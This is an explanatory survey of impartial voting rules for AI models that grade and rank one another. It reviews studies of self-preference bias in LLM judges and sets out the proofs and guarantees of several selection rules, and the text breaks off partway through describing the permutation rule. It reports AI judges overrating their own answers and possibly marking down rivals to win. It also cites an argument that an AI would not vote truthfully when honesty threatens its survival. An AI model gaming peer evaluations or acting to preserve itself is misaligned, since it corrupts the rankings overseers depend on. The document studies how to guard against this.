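# Impartial selection mechanisms for AI systems that judge and rank one another

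## What impartial selection means when AI systems judge one another

Impartial selection is a problem in voting theory. The members of a group choose a winner from among themselves, and the voting rule must give no member any influence over its own chance of winning. Economists and computer scientists first studied the problem in groups of people, such as colleagues who award a prize or scientists who review one another's grant applications. It now also arises with large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because developers use them to grade other models' answers.

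An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer, compares two answers or puts several in order. Such judges can be used to produce a leaderboard, a ranking of models from best to worst. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score each other's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking uses 55,440 scores, and a model's place depends on its peer score, the average it receives from the other eleven. It excludes the scores that models gave themselves because these were less reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.538 for self-scores.

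Judges also choose among candidate answers. A developer can put one question to several models and keep the answer with the most support. Judges can also supply rewards for training, where the developer scores a model's answers with help from other models, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a model this way on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.

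A judge that isn't being ranked gains nothing from the scores it gives, but AI judges are often candidates too, so their scores also affect their own standing. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, mention a proposal that AI systems vote on which of them are out of line with human ethics, and that people destroy those identified. They call it naive to expect a system to vote truthfully when doing so lowers its own chance of survival.

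### Why leaving out self-scores is not enough

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, score each other from 1 to 10 and that no model scores itself.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 8 | 5 |
| From B | 7 | – | 5 |
| From C | 7 | 8 | – |
| Average | 7 | 8 | 5 |

B wins. If A cuts its score for B from 8 to 4 and changes nothing else, B's average falls to 6, A's stays at 7, and A wins without having voted for itself. Any score below 6 from A would have been enough, since it would put B's average under 7. Even C, which both rivals rate worst, can win from the original scores by giving A a 2 and B a 1. The averages of A and B then both drop to 4.5, while C's stays at 5.

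Each judge has less influence over a rival's average as the group grows. With 12 models, each judge supplies one of the eleven scores in that average, so cutting a rival's score from 8 to 4 on every question lowers its average by about 0.36 points, compared with 2 points in the group of three. That still matters when the two leaders are a few tenths of a point apart. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that in their own ranking, which excludes self-scores, a model cannot raise its own peer score but can still change its relative rank through its ratings of competitors. They describe their models as prompted evaluators, not strategic players, and see a use for impartial rules if developers begin to train or prompt models to climb such leaderboards.

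A better rule for combining the reports does not by itself make selection impartial. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), models rank one another and a voting rule merges the rankings. One of the rules, Kemeny-Young, picks the order that disagrees least with the submitted rankings, which reduces the effect of a single odd one. However, the paper treats the models' preferences as fixed and leaves incentives for later study.

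Replacing scores with plain votes doesn't help either. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) shows that the most natural rule, under which the candidate with the most votes wins, is not impartial however it breaks ties. Suppose A votes for B, B for C and C for A. Each has one vote, so the tie-break decides the winner. If it favors A, then A wins, but if A had voted for C, C would have won with two votes. A's own vote therefore determines whether A wins, and the same would be true of B or C if the tie-break favored one of them.

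People do exploit openings of this kind. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) surveys evidence that employees mark down coworkers when competing with them for promotion, and that participants in laboratory contests sabotage rivals' evaluations even when the task is as dull as labeling envelopes. AI judges tend to score their own answers too high, but this does not yet show that they mark rivals down in order to win.

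### The terms in words and symbols

The standard model of the problem starts from a nomination graph, which shows who supports whom. The participants are numbered 1 to *n*, and an arrow runs from *i* to *j* whenever *i* supports *j*. No participant can have an arrow to itself. The vote count of *i* in the graph *G*, written *d*(*i*, *G*), is the number of arrows that point to *i*, and Δ(*G*) is the highest vote count in the graph.

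A selection rule uses the graph *G* to choose a winner, possibly by lottery. Formally, it gives each participant *i* a probability *p*(*i*, *G*) of winning. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so a rule may sometimes leave the prize unawarded. In a rule without a lottery, every probability is 0 or 1.

The rule is impartial if, for every participant *i*,

*p*(*i*, *G*) = *p*(*i*, *G*′) whenever *G* and *G*′ differ only in the arrows that leave *i*.

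The condition means that if everyone else's votes stay fixed, *i* cannot change its own chance of winning by changing its votes. This must hold for every possible set of votes by the others, so *i* cannot improve its chance even if it knows exactly how they voted. However, Moulin notes in *Impartial Peer Evaluation* that a participant's message may still decide who gets the prize if that participant does not.

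The definition also applies when participants score one another. *Impartial Peer Review*, by Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, labels each arrow with the rating that one participant gives another, and requires that the chance of *i*'s proposal being selected not depend on the ratings *i* gives. Averaging fails this test in the three-model example, because A's chance of winning goes from 0 to 1 when A changes one rating.

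Impartiality alone is easy to get. A rule that always names participant 1 is impartial, and so is a lottery that ignores the votes and gives everyone the same chance. Neither is any use, which is why the field needs a measure of how much support a rule's winner has. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, introduced the approximation ratio for this purpose. A rule has ratio α, a number between 0 and 1, if for every graph

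Σ *p*(*i*, *G*) · *d*(*i*, *G*) ≥ α · Δ(*G*),

where the sum runs over all participants. The left side is the vote count that the winner has on average over the rule's lottery, and the ratio is the share of the highest vote count that the rule secures in the worst case. The blind lottery has ratio 1/*n*, one twelfth in a group of 12. (Alon and colleagues write the fraction the other way up, so their 4 is ¼ here.)

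The ratio is severe on small contests. Suppose that one participant has a single vote and the others have none. A rule that picks the wrong winner here secures a share of 0, although it missed by only one vote. In a large group a rule might pick a winner with 480 votes over a leader with 500, which is a share of 0.96 and a miss of 20. Earlier researchers had pointed out that the worst cases for the ratio are graphs with few votes. For that reason Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, proposed to measure the difference instead. The additive gap of a rule for *n* participants is

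max { Δ(*G*) − Σ *p*(*i*, *G*) · *d*(*i*, *G*) },

with the maximum taken over all graphs on *n* participants. It is the largest number of votes by which the winner can fall short of the most-supported participant, again on average over any lottery. A rule with a small gap and no lottery always picks the leader when the lead is wide.

Both measures compare the winner with the votes, not with the truth. If the votes favor the wrong model, a rule with a perfect ratio of 1 will pick the wrong model every time.

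### Impartial does not mean truthful

Under an impartial rule, a participant gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth about the others. In game-theoretic terms, Holzman and Moulin describe every strategy of every player as dominant, which means that whatever a participant reports, no other report would have given it a better chance of being selected. A judge that gives all its rivals a 5 without reading their answers is therefore as likely to be selected as it would be if it read them carefully.

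Alon and colleagues call their impartial rules strategyproof, a word economists use when an honest report is always at least as good for the participant as any other. Olckers and Walsh explain that impartiality and strategyproofness coincide when participants care only about their own chance of winning. Under an impartial rule, every report is equally good for such a participant, which the word "strategyproof" somewhat obscures. Olckers and Walsh warn that this indifference allows bad outcomes to persist. If careless votes lead to a poor winner, no voter has a selfish reason to vote differently.

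Some theorists assume that participants with nothing at stake tell the truth. This is fairly plausible for people, who have little reason to hide an honest opinion when it can't hurt them. But a language model with nothing at stake will produce whatever judgment its training disposes it to produce, which may be careful or careless.

The argument for impartial selection does not depend on models having motives. Suppose a developer rewards a model during training whenever it wins a contest in which it also judges. If the contest uses plain averages, the model earns more reward by giving strong rivals low scores, and training reinforces that habit. Under an impartial rule, the model's scores for others do not affect its expected reward, so the reward does not encourage the model to either distort those scores or improve them.

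A different family of methods does pay for honesty. Peer prediction rewards a participant according to how well its report helps to predict the reports of others. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, a separate model, the expert, estimates how probable participant *t*'s answer is, first without help and then after seeing participant *s*'s answer to the same question. The reward to *s* is

log Pr(*t*'s answer, given *s*'s answer) − log Pr(*t*'s answer).

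If the answer from *s* raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, *s* receives a reward of log 2, about 0.69; if it lowers the estimate to 0.1, *s* loses the same amount. The idea is that honest, informative answers reflect the state of the world and so tend to help predict other answers. When all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, rewards of this kind restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious training, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

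Peer prediction encourages honesty by making a participant's payoff depend on its own report, a dependence that an impartial rule removes. Its guarantee is also conditional: honesty is the best reply when the others are honest, whereas an impartial rule protects the outcome from self-serving votes whatever the others do. Qiu and colleagues also reward answers to questions, not judgments of competitors for the same prize. Olckers and Walsh describe attempts to adapt the method to such judgments, but they note that payment for truth is hard to apply to matters of opinion, where a participant can always say that its report is what it thinks.

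### From dividing a dollar to choosing a winner

The idea of impartiality began with the problem of dividing money. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) asked how business partners should split a profit when each has an opinion about what the others contributed. They imposed two conditions. The first is that no partner says anything about her own share, which removes what they call "overt partiality" and corresponds to leaving out self-scores. The second is that no partner's report affects her own share, which removes the covert form, where she understates a colleague's contribution to increase her own share. The field now uses "impartiality" to mean only the second condition.

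With three partners, X, Y and Z, only one rule meets both conditions and also follows the partners' opinions whenever these are consistent. X's share is 1 divided by the sum of 1, Y's opinion of how much Z deserves relative to X, and Z's opinion of how much Y deserves relative to X. Suppose all three agree that Y deserves twice as much as either of the others. Then X gets 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25 cents, Y gets 50 and Z gets 25. If X instead claims that Y and Z deserve the same, X still gets 25 cents, but Y's share drops to 40 cents, Z's rises to about 33, and nearly 2 cents go to nobody. Some waste is unavoidable with three partners whenever their opinions conflict, but de Clippel and colleagues found impartial rules for four or more partners that always pay out the whole dollar.

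Choosing a single winner for a prize that cannot be split turned out to be harder. Two groups studied the problem independently. In a 2011 conference paper, Alon, Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz let participants vote for as many others as they like and asked what share of the highest vote count an impartial rule can guarantee. Their examples were search engines that pick the top few from websites linking to one another, and conferences whose reviewers have submitted their own papers. Holzman and Moulin gave each participant one vote and asked which reasonable properties a rule can combine with impartiality. Both groups found firm limits on what impartial rules can achieve, and Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, later settled the best ratio for choosing one winner.

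Prizes awarded by peers are common. Caragiannis and colleagues cite the English footballers' award for player of the year, which the players vote on themselves and value because their opponents decide it. Grant review is the most practical case. The US National Science Foundation tried a system in which applicants reviewed one another. As Kurokawa and colleagues describe it, each applicant ranked seven rival proposals, each proposal received points based on these rankings, and an applicant whose ranking resembled the consensus earned a small bonus for her own proposal. They object that applicants could often advance their own proposals by giving strong competitors low scores, even though they would lose part of the bonus. The bonus also rewards reviewers for guessing what others think. Yet dropping it might be worse, according to *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning,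 and Apportionment* (2016), because nothing would then offset the gain from marking rivals down.

In all these cases the theory assumes that a participant has a selfish interest in winning but a disinterested opinion of everyone else, and the rule keeps the interest from distorting the opinion. With AI judges, the opinion itself may be biased. In the earlier example, A may have learned to give B a 4 because low scores for rivals are rewarded, or A may sincerely prefer its own style of writing and find B's answers poor. Under an impartial rule, there is no need to find out which, since the 4 can't help A win in either case. But it can still change the winner from B to C. And if C was built from the same base model as A and shares its taste, C's scores may make A win without any help from A's own. For any impartial rule, we therefore need to ask which of these kinds of favoritism it removes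 and how much accuracy it loses, because every such rule must sometimes pass over the model with the most votes.

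## How strongly AI judges favor their own answers

The case for impartial rules depends partly on how strongly AI judges favor their own answers when no rule prevents it. Researchers call this bias self-preference when a judge favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. Judges in the experiments below gain nothing by voting for themselves, so the experiments measure sincere bias rather than attempts to win. Estimates range from no bias to about three places in a ranking of eight answers, and much of the variation comes from how each study determines an answer's quality.

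### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate tests which was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When two models judged the same pairs, the preference scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1, so at least one of them overrated its own summaries.

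The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. Across the trained versions, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries, followed the same linear relationship. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove it. The order of the summaries also affected the judges' choices. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

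*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human ones, which the previous experiment did not do. It used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models in the study. Three weaker models showed a slight bias against their own replies.

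Wataoka and colleagues proposed that AI judges favor their own answers because the text is familiar, not because they recognize it as theirs. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, as its own text usually is. Four of the six models whose perplexities they could compute favored predictable replies more than people did. When perplexity was the same, most of the six also treated their own replies and other models' replies alike. GPT-4, the most biased judge, was not among the six, so the explanation remains untested for it. If the explanation is correct, a judge also favors any rival that writes the way it does.

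### When a judge deserves its own vote

A judge that often ranks its own answer first may be right to do so. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges together also put Opus first in 69.3% of their rankings. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though it placed them above only 30.2% of the competing answers.

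To separate bias from merit, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Some use questions with known answers, and others use human votes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the majority view of three outside models.

Given such a standard, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into two parts. Let accuracy be the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better than the rival's. The bias is the judge's average probability of voting for itself minus that accuracy, which works out as

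bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognized merit.

Unearned credit is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognized merit is the probability that it votes against its own answer when that answer is better.

Suppose a judge's answers are better 70% of the time. It votes for itself in 90% of the cases where it should win and in 50% of those where it should lose, or 78% of the time overall. Its bias is the share of wrong votes for itself minus the share of wrong votes against itself, which is a small 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08. If it voted for itself in only 75% of the cases where it should win, the bias would be slightly negative, at −0.025, even though it would still vote for itself in half of the cases where it should lose. Because the two kinds of error can cancel out, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on unearned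 credit, the votes a judge gives itself when its answer is worse.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Unearned credit is also a flawed measure, because it can count errors that don't come from self-preference. A judge that picks at random votes for its own inferior answers half the time without favoring itself. The questions a judge answered wrongly also tend to be ones it finds hard, so its verdicts on them are likely to be poor whoever wrote the answers.

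Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. For a math problem that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, they record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the right one. Then they replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same problem and ask the judge again. They count self-preference as the first probability minus the second. If several other models got the problem wrong, they average over all of them. For tasks with no single right answer, such as translation, outside models decide which answers are inferior.

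They applied this control to 37,448 queries, with 16 models as judges. A selection of the results follows.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
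| Gemma 2 9B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math problems | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math problems | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

A negative figure means that the judge accepted other models' inferior answers more often than its own. On reading comprehension, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 36.5% of the time. A judge's figure can also change sign between tasks, as it does for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B.

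Roytburg and colleagues summarize the effect of the control as 89.6%. Their abstract describes this figure as a possible reduction in measurement error, while their introduction describes it as the share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. The individual results match the introduction's description, since the control removes an average of 89.6% of the measured bias across the 50 combinations of judge and task other than news summaries. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, where the excess turned negative, so it does not mean that each judge keeps a tenth of its bias. Of all 54 combinations, 28 still show statistically significant self-preference.

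The remaining bias is concentrated in certain models and tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, the excess rises steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. All three judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on translation and on truthfulness still showed a significant bias. On math problems only two of eleven did, and the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on just 20 wrong answers.

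The control works best on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. Losing summaries can be worse by a little or a lot, so the substitute may differ in quality from the summary it replaces. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-4 may have preferred their losing summaries because they were better than its own. This weakens the apparent reversal of the 2024 finding on the same collections of news articles. For math, code and exam questions, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge and once using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The excess for Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed positive both times.

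The uncorrected figures still matter to a developer who only wants the right winner, because a wrong answer gains a vote when the judge that wrote it backs it, even if the judge just can't see the mistake. The control shows how much of the problem comes from authorship and how much from the judge's lack of ability.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, graded every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same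 both times.

Yang and colleagues measured bias by subtracting a baseline from the rate at which a model chose its own answer. The baseline was the rate at which the model chose a given answer when both came from other models and were just as good. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored those of other models, and three did neither. The average bias across all 20 models was less than 0.02.

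More capable judges were not fairer. Yang and colleagues tested each model on 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 models chose the better one at least 80% of the time. Six favored themselves and four favored others by more than 0.08, while three stayed within that margin. LongCat chose the better answer most often, 87% of the time, but was also the most biased toward itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 and an earlier DeepSeek-V3 both scored 82%, yet their biases were 0.226 and 0.024, respectively. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either.

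The baseline for these figures includes each pair of outside answers in both orders, so it reflects how decisive a judge is but little of its taste. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would like it too, and the method would count that as self-preference. Claude's negative figure could likewise arise if judges in general mark down its style. The grades that define equal quality are also approximate, since the two graders' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.658. Yang and colleagues report stronger bias on explanations than on other requests, but two of their tables give very different figures for the same model on the same kind of task, so the breakdown by task is hard to rely on.

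### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In all the main experiments so far, the judge did not know who had written what. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested what changes when it does know. To remove differences in writing style, they gave ten recent models a task that involves no writing. Each model produced 30 sets of 20 items, chosen from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story. The same models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

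Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's sets, leaving out two judges that gave almost every set one of the same two scores. The average self-preference that remained was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

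This result is an average, however. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they again found no significant overall bias, but the effect had a typical spread of 0.41 to 0.63 points across judges. Some judges may well favor their own sets while others mark them down.

The second experiment used pairs of sets that a judge had rated almost equally, one selected by the judge itself and one by another model. The judge then rated each set again, labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

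| | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average rating by 0.43 points, and the true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges rated sets higher with the "own" label than with the other one. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six judges gave higher ratings to work labeled as their own and lower ratings to work labeled as others'. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. The effect was weaker when the judges rated research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. There, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

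Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar in 2024. When they swapped the labels on two summaries in one of their collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary that carried their own label. Llama 2 did not, and none of the three models clearly did so in the other collection.

Ansari and colleagues found no such boost. When they put the true author's name on every answer to 200 of their medical questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The two results are compatible because the labels were different. "Your own" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model connects the name with itself. Ansari and colleagues also showed all eight answers side by side with true names, while Chae and colleagues showed one set at a time. In a contest among models, the words "your answer" in the instructions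 therefore pose the clearest risk. Hiding names does not remove the bias, since most of the self-preference Ansari and colleagues measured was present without them.

### Where the bias persists and why the studies disagree

The medical study is the strongest evidence that current models still favor their own text. Its main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author.

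Since a rank of 1 is best, a positive figure means that a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. All eight judges rank the same list, so neither a strong answer nor a generous judge can produce a positive figure by itself. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight figures were positive, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, Sol ranked its own answers between first and second, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

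Random ranking could explain some of the measured bias, but not all of it. A judge that ranks at random puts every answer near the middle on average, so a weak model appears biased toward itself and a strong one appears biased against itself. Such noise may explain part of the bias measured for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. It would lower the measured bias for Opus, whose answers ranked first, but Opus still showed a bias of 0.97 places.

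The bias was about as large, at 1.26 places, when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria and asked only for an overall ranking. It was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which rankings are right. In principle, a model could rank its own answer higher because it alone understands the question, but it is hard to see how that could be true of all eight models at once.

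A contest that collects scores could also find a different amount of self-preference in a model than one that collects rankings. In the same set of judgments, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but showed bias toward them in its rankings, placing them above 93.7% of the competition.

Precise criteria don't remove judges' bias toward their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges yes-or-no questions whose answers a program could check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On code, eight of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient toward themselves. Most of these were up to about twice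 as likely to pass their own failures as those of unrelated models, but GPT-oss-120B was 6 times as likely and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. On simple instructions, such as to avoid commas, only two judges showed a significant effect.

The ratio of 20 should be interpreted with caution. GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, so it rarely passed any model's failures, and a ratio with a very small denominator can be enormous. GPT-5's own failures also come from problems it got wrong, while other models' failures include many it could easily detect. The substitute answers were meant to remove this imbalance. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for item difficulty. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges, and the largest distortion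 for any model was about 10 points.

The pattern extends to models that work with images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions. After adjusting for how generously each model scored and how good its captions were, they found that all 12 favored their own. Because the adjusted results are in standard deviations, they show that the models scored themselves unusually high, but not by how many points.

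Chae and colleagues' blind experiment thus differs somewhat from the other studies in its result, most likely because its judges assessed a different kind of material. In the medical and caption studies, judges could see each model's wording, choice of evidence and idea of a complete answer. In the story task, every set draws on the same 200 sentences. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should still have had an effect, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns the predictability of wording, which the story task holds constant. The absence of bias in that task is therefore consistent with the view that judges respond to how text is written, and it is little evidence about contests between written answers.

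Roytburg and colleagues' results may differ from the medical ones for more than one reason. Most of the judges in the substitute-answer experiments date from 2024, and many are small, whereas the medical study used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The two measures also differ in how they treat a mistake that the judge shares with the answer. A model that has learned something false about a drug will include it in its answer and then rank that answer highly. Ansari and colleagues' measure counts this as self-preference. In the substitute-answer experiments, the judge would also favor a substitute with the same mistake, which would remove much of the effect from the measured self-preference.

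Self-preference remains under the better controls, but it varies by model and task. It is large for the GPT-5.6 models on medical questions and clear for the bigger Qwen2.5 models on exam questions, while several smaller models show none on math. Yang and colleagues also found models that are biased against their own answers. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference by applying one standard discount to every model's vote for itself. The developer would have to measure each judge on each task and repeat the work whenever a model changes, whereas an impartial rule doesn't require these measurements.

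## Choosing one winner: how impartial rules work and what they guarantee

An impartial rule must sometimes pass over the participant with the most votes, so theorists have worked out how far the winner's support can fall short of the highest. Most of this work uses a model in which each participant may vote for any number of others, including none.

### Two participants who vote for each other

The approximation ratio of a rule is the share of the highest vote count that it secures in the worst case. Alon and colleagues show that this ratio is 0 for every impartial rule without a lottery, whatever the size of the group. Suppose that *a* and *b* vote for each other and nobody else votes. The rule names at most one winner, so at least one of the two, say *b*, loses. If *b* then withdraws its vote, it must still lose, because under an impartial rule its own vote can't affect whether it wins.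 But *b* is now the only participant with any votes, so the rule names either someone with no votes or nobody.

A lottery only partly avoids this result. When *a* and *b* vote for each other, their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them, say *b*, has a chance of at most 1/2. If *b* withdraws its vote, its chance stays the same under an impartial rule. The only vote left is for *b*, so the winner has at most half a vote on average, compared with a maximum of 1, and so no impartial rule can have a ratio above 1/2.

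Both proofs use a contest with almost no votes, in which a single vote determines whether the result is perfect or worthless. A developer can prevent such contests by instructing every model to vote. This helps rules that use a lottery, as later results show, but does little for rules that don't.

### When every participant names exactly one other

For groups in which each participant must nominate exactly one other, Holzman and Moulin considered two modest conditions besides impartiality:

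- Positive unanimity: a participant nominated by all the others wins.
- Negative unanimity: a participant nominated by nobody does not win.

They proved that no impartial rule meets both conditions if it uses no lottery and always names a winner.

The proof is short for three participants. Suppose A nominates B, B nominates C and C nominates A. Someone must win, and the argument is the same whoever it is, so suppose A wins. Then A switches its nomination from B to C. Both A and B now nominate C, so positive unanimity requires that C win. But only A's vote has changed, so impartiality requires that A still win.

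In larger groups, a rule can meet either condition without the other. Holzman and Moulin's "majority with default" names one participant in advance as the default and ignores its vote. Anyone with a clear majority of the other votes wins, and if nobody has one, the default wins. A unanimous favorite always wins under this rule, but the default can win with no votes. Another rule picks whoever participant 1 nominates. Its winner always has at least one vote, but participant 1 can never win, even if everyone else nominates it.

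The ratio is correspondingly low. If a rule never picks a participant without votes, it must in some contest pass over a participant with *n* − 1 votes. Only one vote is left for anyone else, so the winner has 1 vote and the ratio is at most 1/(*n* − 1). With 12 models, that is 1/11. A blind lottery also achieves at least this ratio on average, because its winner has an average of one vote when 12 models cast 12 votes, and the leader can have at most 11.

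Holzman and Moulin's second result is more awkward for leaderboard designers. As *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) restates it, the result concerns rules with anonymous ballots, where the winner depends on how many nominations each participant receives but not on who made them. If such a rule is impartial, uses no lottery and always names a winner, it must name the same winner every time. A useful rule that meets those three conditions therefore cannot rely on vote totals alone, and has to take into account who cast each vote and count some participants' votes differently from others'.

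### Dividing the group into judges and candidates

The simplest way to do this is to separate the judges from the candidates. In the two-group split, a partition rule that Alon and colleagues proposed, a coin toss makes each participant either a judge or a candidate. Only votes from judges to candidates count. The candidate with the most counted votes wins, and a random draw breaks any tie. If there are no candidates, the rule picks a participant at random.

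The split is impartial because a judge normally can't win and a candidate's votes don't count. The one exception is when everyone is a judge, and the rule then picks a winner without using the votes.

Its guarantee takes only two steps to derive. Let the leader have Δ votes. With probability 1/2, the leader is a candidate. In that case, each of its supporters is a judge with probability 1/2, so on average Δ/2 of its votes count. The winner has at least as many counted votes as the leader, so the winner's average vote count is at least

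½ × Δ/2 = Δ/4.

The derivation counts nothing from contests in which the leader is a judge, but including them would not raise the guarantee above 1/4. If the only vote in a large group goes from *u* to *v*, then *v* has almost no chance of winning unless *v* is a candidate and *u* is a judge, which happens a quarter of the time.

Fischer and Klimm showed that the split does better when the leader has more support. For an even number of votes Δ, the ratio is at least

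1/2 − C(Δ, Δ/2) / 2^(Δ+2),

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the leader's supporters. This comes to 0.375 for a leader with two votes and about 0.44 for one with ten. It can never go much above 1/2, because the leader is a judge half of the time and the other participants may have no votes at all.

### The permutation rule

To do better, a rule has to avoid excluding half of the group at the start. Fischer and Klimm first divided the participants into more than two groups, which take their turns one after another. The rule keeps one provisional winner from the groups already seen and compares it with the members of the next group. With *k* groups the ratio is at least (*k* − 1)/(2*k*), which is 1/3 for three groups and 0.45 for ten. The permutation rule is the extreme case, in which each participant forms its own group. It works as follows:

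1. Put the participants in random order. The first becomes the provisional winner, with a tally of 0.
2. Take the next participant as the challenger. Count its votes from everyone earlier in the order, except the provisional winner.
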